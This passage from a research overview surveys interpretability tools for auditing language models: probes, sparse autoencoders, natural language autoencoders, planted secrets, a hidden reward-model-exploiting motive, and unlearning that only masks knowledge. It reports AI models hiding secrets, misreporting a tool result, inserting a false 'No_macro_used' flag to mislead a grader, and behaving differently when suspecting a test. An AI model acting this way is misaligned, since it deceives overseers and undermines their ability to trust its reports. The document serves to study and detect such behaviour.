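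Kantamneni and colleagues also found shortcuts of this kind. One feature showed that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI writing ended more often with a full stop. Another picked out sentences that a well-known grammar dataset had wrongly labelled as correct. They could find the same problems without an autoencoder by running a plain probe over a large collection of text and looking at the highest-scoring tokens. This took more work, and Kantamneni and Engels think it could fail if the shortcut was only the second or third most important thing the probe had learned.

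Sparse features could also help explain why a plain probe raised a particular alarm. A linear probe's score is w · x plus a constant, and an autoencoder splits the activation x into features with strengths cⱼ and directions fⱼ, plus an error e. Leaving out constants, the score therefore splits as well:

w · x = c₁(w · f₁) + c₂(w · f₂) + … + w · e

Suppose a probe gives an honest "I don't know" a score of 2.0, and any score above 1.0 triggers an alarm. A feature for denials of knowledge has strength 4.0 and a dot product of 0.4 with the probe's direction, so it contributes 1.6 to the score. A feature for hazardous topics contributes 0.3, and the dictionary's reconstruction error contributes the remaining 0.1. The alarm came mostly from the wording of the reply, so a checker could discount it. If the reconstruction error had contributed 1.6, the dictionary could not explain the alarm. The method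 depends on accurate feature labels, and it describes only the probe, which may not use the same information as the model.

Marks thinks interpretable features have the most potential where no labelled data can separate two explanations of a detector's behavior. In the diamond thought experiment, for example, the reporter might report either what the AI knows or what people would conclude. Someone could in principle identify the features that represent people's opinions and remove them from the detector.

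Marks and colleagues had similarly removed the gender features from a classifier that relied on gender to guess people's professions from their biographies. They did this without needing examples that separated gender from profession. Later work showed that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than they had thought. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise in practice if researchers put enough effort into collecting data. That seems too optimistic for cases like the diamond. But someone would still have to recognise the right features, and in *The Secret Agenda* most of the features labelled as deception stayed inactive while the model lied.

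## Auditing a model for knowledge it conceals

A lie detector needs a statement to judge, but a model may be concealing something nobody has asked about. An auditor then has to search for it by questioning the model and reading its activations. To test a search method, researchers train a model to keep a particular secret and count how often an auditor using the method uncovers it.

### Three planted secrets

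Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they have it:

- The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says the word.
- The User Gender model gives advice that suits a woman (or, in another version, a man) and claims to have no information about the user's gender.
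- The Secret Side Constraint model receives an instruction in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. It follows the instruction, for example by replying in exactly three sentences, and never reveals it.

The researchers first confirmed that the models had learned their secrets. For example, they asked the User Gender model questions with two possible answers, the correct one depending on the user's gender. It did about as well as an unmodified model did when told the user's gender.

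A smaller language model then acted as the auditor. It knew what kind of secret to look for and saw one exchange with the model, sometimes together with evidence from the model's activations. One kind of evidence was a list of sparse autoencoder features. To leave out features that are active on almost any text, Cywiński and colleagues ranked them by

score = (average strength on the chosen tokens) × log(1/d)

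where d is the share of ordinary tokens that activate the feature. Suppose a feature for polite replies has an average strength of 2.0 and is active on half of all tokens, while a feature for women's health has an average strength of 0.5 and is active on one token in a thousand. With natural logarithms, their scores are about 1.4 and 3.5, so the auditor would see the health feature first.

On ordinary requests, where the reply itself contained clues, these features and the logit lens each made the auditor more successful in most settings. The logit lens converts an activation from a middle layer directly into likely next words. The same evidence from the original model, before it had learned a secret, mostly didn't help and sometimes misled the auditor. Lists of words helped more than written descriptions of features, perhaps because most of the secrets were single words.

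When the auditor's evidence came from direct questions about the secret, the most effective methods were to write the beginning of the model's answer, "My secret is:", and let the model continue, or to have it write the user's next message. These methods don't use activations, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and the encoded instructions. The white-box methods did better than reading the reply alone, but much worse than these two. Every method largely failed on the Taboo model, although asking for the word in another language helped.

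Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker white-box results by pointing out that a model can refuse a question without retrieving the answer. For example, the reply "I can't tell you that" doesn't depend on the user's gender. A refusal may therefore be a poor time to read the activations. An auditor might learn more by asking for health advice, which the model can't tailor to the user without using what it knows.

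The test was easier than a real audit because the auditor knew there was a secret and could guess gender correctly half the time. A model with no secret would also complete "My secret is:", so an auditor who didn't know whether a secret existed would have trouble telling a real secret from an invented one.

The way researchers plant a secret can also make white-box methods look more effective than they are. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and User Gender models only on a few hundred conversations related to the secret. This biased the models' activations toward the secret and made white-box methods unrealistically effective on the Taboo model. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as many unrelated conversations.

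### A hidden motive

A harder kind of audit looks for the reason behind a model's behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks et al. (2025) trained for an "auditing game". The model's training text included fake documents about an Oxford study of reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. The made-up study lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as liking recipes with chocolate, and others are harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

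An auditor who notices that the model puts chocolate in every recipe has found only a symptom. To win the game, the auditor has to discover that the model knows its odd habits exploit errors in reward models.

In 2025, Bricken and colleagues gave this task to AI agents equipped with a sparse autoencoder. The agents could succeed if the autoencoder's training data included the documents about the Oxford study, but failed if it didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating training data. That would be less useful in a real audit, where such documents may be extremely rare. They may not even exist, since a model could also develop a motive by combining information from many sources.

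### Describing activations in words

Their alternative is the natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short text instead of a list of features. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description z, usually four or five short passages.
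2. The reconstructor receives only z and produces an estimate of the original activation, R(z).

Training both copies together minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a more accurate reconstruction. The researchers measure the result as the fraction of variance explained:

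FVE = 1 − (average reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

If the variance is 0.50 and the error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8, so they leave part of each activation undescribed, as sparse autoencoders do.

This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To make this less likely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on summaries of text that Claude had written, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. They also tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their passages or translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly less accurate, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

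Researchers can also use a description to set up a causal test. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula included the reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation at that token. This increased the share of odd answers more than a random change did.

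The test supports the description, because the edit contained no number that the model could repeat. But the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Natural language autoencoders in the auditing game

For the auditing game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on generic text, without the documents about the Oxford study. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the paper that introduced the game. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents that couldn't search the target's training data discovered the motive 12 to 15% of the time with the NLA, and less than 3% of the time without it, even if they had other interpretability tools.

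In a typical successful audit, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and ran the NLA on the reply. Some of the descriptions labelled the chocolate as a case of known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting this habit to the others. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help the agents in any version of the test, including those where they could search the training data.

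The comparison isn't quite equal, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the target. Its weights already contained information about the Oxford study, while the sparse autoencoder had to learn everything from generic text. Given an activation about chocolate, the verbalizer might have added the link to reward models from its own weights. In that case, an auditor would still have learned that the target's weights contain this information, but not whether the target was using it while writing the recipe. Researchers could test this by starting the verbalizer from a copy of Haiku that hadn't been trained on the documents.

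The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers trained the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned the individual habits but never the reward models. Auditors of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to use, so their success rate may be even lower than 12 to 15%.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

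Anthropic also used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool for running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus had instructions to report results accurately, but it reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, misrepresenting what the tool had returned.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where Opus misreported the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

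The researchers checked this explanation with an attribution graph built from sparse autoencoder features. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while Opus was processing the problem, and they outweighed a feature for a number ending in 92 that was active on the tool's output. Sparse features were useful because the researchers already had a specific explanation to test. The graph supports the part of the explanation about the earlier answer, but it can't show whether the model intended to deceive.

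In another case, an early version of Opus sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. These examples strongly confirm the suspicion because they are evidence from outside the model.

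NLAs also revealed a possible attempt to mislead in Claude Mythos Preview, another model that Anthropic audited. The model had to complete a programming task without using macros, which are reusable shortcuts in code. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Detecting this false statement required no tool, but the NLA's descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task, which may explain why the model added it. The model's written output contained none of this reasoning.

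### Unspoken suspicion of a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in normal use, so auditors want to know whether it does. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus reads that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, it did not blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but the NLA's descriptions included the phrase "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

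To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each reply and had a language model judge whether the NLA's description of each token indicated awareness of a test. They counted a reply as showing awareness if at least one description did. Anthropic reports that this happened in 16% of replies in a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The figure was below 1% in ordinary conversations that users had made available for training.

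Counting a reply as aware on the basis of a single token makes the measure sensitive to rare mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and its mistakes were independent, the share of replies with at least one false flag would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The ordinary conversations are therefore an important control. Another control used coding sessions within Anthropic. The judge flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both of which were about designing evaluations, and the researchers treat this 4% as roughly noise. The measure was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never expressed suspicion in its text.

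They also tested whether the measure changed when the model's suspicion should have changed. Steering the model toward the idea of being tested raised the measure, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it. Rewriting test prompts as realistic requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

These results are good evidence that the descriptions track a representation of testing. They are weaker evidence of a belief as Herrmann and Levinstein use the term, which would require the model to use this representation when deciding what to do. A prompt formatted like an exam could activate the representation without affecting the model's behaviour.

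The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, Opus expressed suspicion in its text more often than the NLA detected it. The 50 tokens came from replies of several thousand tokens and often fell outside the relevant passage. Even descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it.

### Invented descriptions

An NLA's output can also contain fabricated details. For a text about Korean historical records, the output named a source that the text never mentioned. An auditor can easily catch such mistakes by reading the text, but has no comparable record for checking claims about what the model was thinking.

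Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the checkable mistakes to find out which claims deserve more trust. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. They also tried using the reconstructor to tell true claims from false ones, by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much the reconstruction worsened. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims.

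A claim about a model's thinking could be wrong even if the verbalizer repeats it. If the verbalizer has learned that tests of AI systems often involve suspicion, it could mention suspicion at every token of a test, whether or not the model is suspicious. This is one reason the researchers look for support from other methods.

A sparse autoencoder is less able than an NLA to introduce details that aren't in an activation, because it only multiplies and adds the activation's numbers. It also takes much less compute to run. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so using it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. For such transcripts, an auditor has to choose which tokens to examine and could miss the relevant ones.

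### Neurons in finetuned models

An auditor can also examine a model's own neurons. In their second study, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and by the words they promote, using the J-lens to estimate those words. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

For their audits, the researchers compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article about the research, describes a test on 68 finetuned models, 58 of which had a hidden behaviour, such as promoting a false fact, assuming the user's gender or keeping a Taboo word secret. The other ten had none. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't know what any of the models had learned. It audited each of the 58 models three times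 with each set of tools.

| Tools | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Also steering along the direction that finetuning changed most | 61% |
| Also neuron readings | 75% |

Neuron readings can help an auditor identify a hidden behaviour that never appears during the audit. One model would bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027, and none of the audit's prompts mentioned that year. The auditor with neuron readings still identified the behaviour in all three attempts.

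The comparison requires access to the original model, and its results may partly depend on how narrow the finetuning was. Training on one subject can leave traces that are unusually easy to read, as with the first version of the Taboo model. A behaviour that emerged gradually over months of varied training might be spread over many more neurons.

### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Shone and Dunlap also examined 23 models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous knowledge. A model that has really lost the knowledge is honest when it says it doesn't know. They used WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

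In the usual test, a model answers each multiple-choice question by giving a letter. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, the result expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of the four answers. According to 新智元, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

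General knowledge could explain part of this, since a right answer may sound more plausible than the others. Experiments on the models' internals provide stronger evidence. In several models, returning a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. In 15 of 18 cases in their first study, Shone and Dunlap had needed to disable between 44 and 273 neurons to remove a single fact. A few dozen neurons are therefore unlikely to contain many separate facts, and restoring them probably removed an obstacle to knowledge stored elsewhere.

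The unlearning methods blocked the answer in two main ways. Some, including those that looked most successful on the usual test, made text about cybersecurity trigger a disturbance that disrupted the model's later computation. For two of these, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers identified the direction in which unlearning shifted the activations and removed the shift. This raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Four other methods let the answer develop in the middle layers and suppressed it near the output.

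This doesn't mean that the models were lying. Training had blocked the answer, and the model may have been unable to retrieve it in that context, so "I don't know" could be a fair answer. But anyone who took that reply as proof that the knowledge was gone would be wrong.

Studies that didn't examine the models' internals support the same conclusion. In 2024, Deeb and Roger finetuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on others that the models couldn't have inferred from the first set. Accuracy recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) found that models that seemed to have forgotten information on standard tests could still reveal it when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts.

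### How developers use these tools

Developers increasingly want to read activations because a model's text may reveal less of its thinking. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes monitoring activations and investigating incidents, including one in which a Claude model attacked a real software project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

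OpenAI has described a way to investigate unexpected behaviour with sparse autoencoder features when two closely related models are available. Researchers first pick out the features whose activity differs most between the models. They then steer a model with each of these features, and another language model judges whether the unexpected behaviour becomes more or less common. This causal check takes too much compute to run on every feature, so the method can miss the feature that causes the behaviour if its activity differs only slightly between the two models.

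Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also become more selective about its methods. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith, Nanda and their colleagues describe moving from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models toward problems where they can measure practical progress.

### Finding a secret and ruling one out

Finding a secret takes only one successful lead, which the auditor can then confirm by other means. A method that works 15% of the time is useful for this, especially if the auditor can repeat it. If each attempt in the auditing game were independent, ten attempts would uncover the motive with a probability of

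1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%

But repeated attempts with the same NLA aren't independent. If it reads the wrong layer, they could all fail.

Certifying that a model has no secret is much harder, because the auditor needs to know how often the method would miss any kind of secret the model might have. Success rates on planted secrets don't measure this, since researchers chose those secrets and usually added them in a short round of extra training. In the auditing game and in the tests by Cywiński and colleagues, the auditor also knew there was something to find.

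An auditor also has to avoid reporting hidden behaviours in models that have none. The 75% in Shone and Dunlap's test covers only the models with a hidden behaviour, so false alarms have to be measured on the ten clean models. With so few models, even an auditor that correctly cleared all ten could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, considered a similar problem in October 2026, when it reviewed the evidence on misalignment in Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"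 and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.
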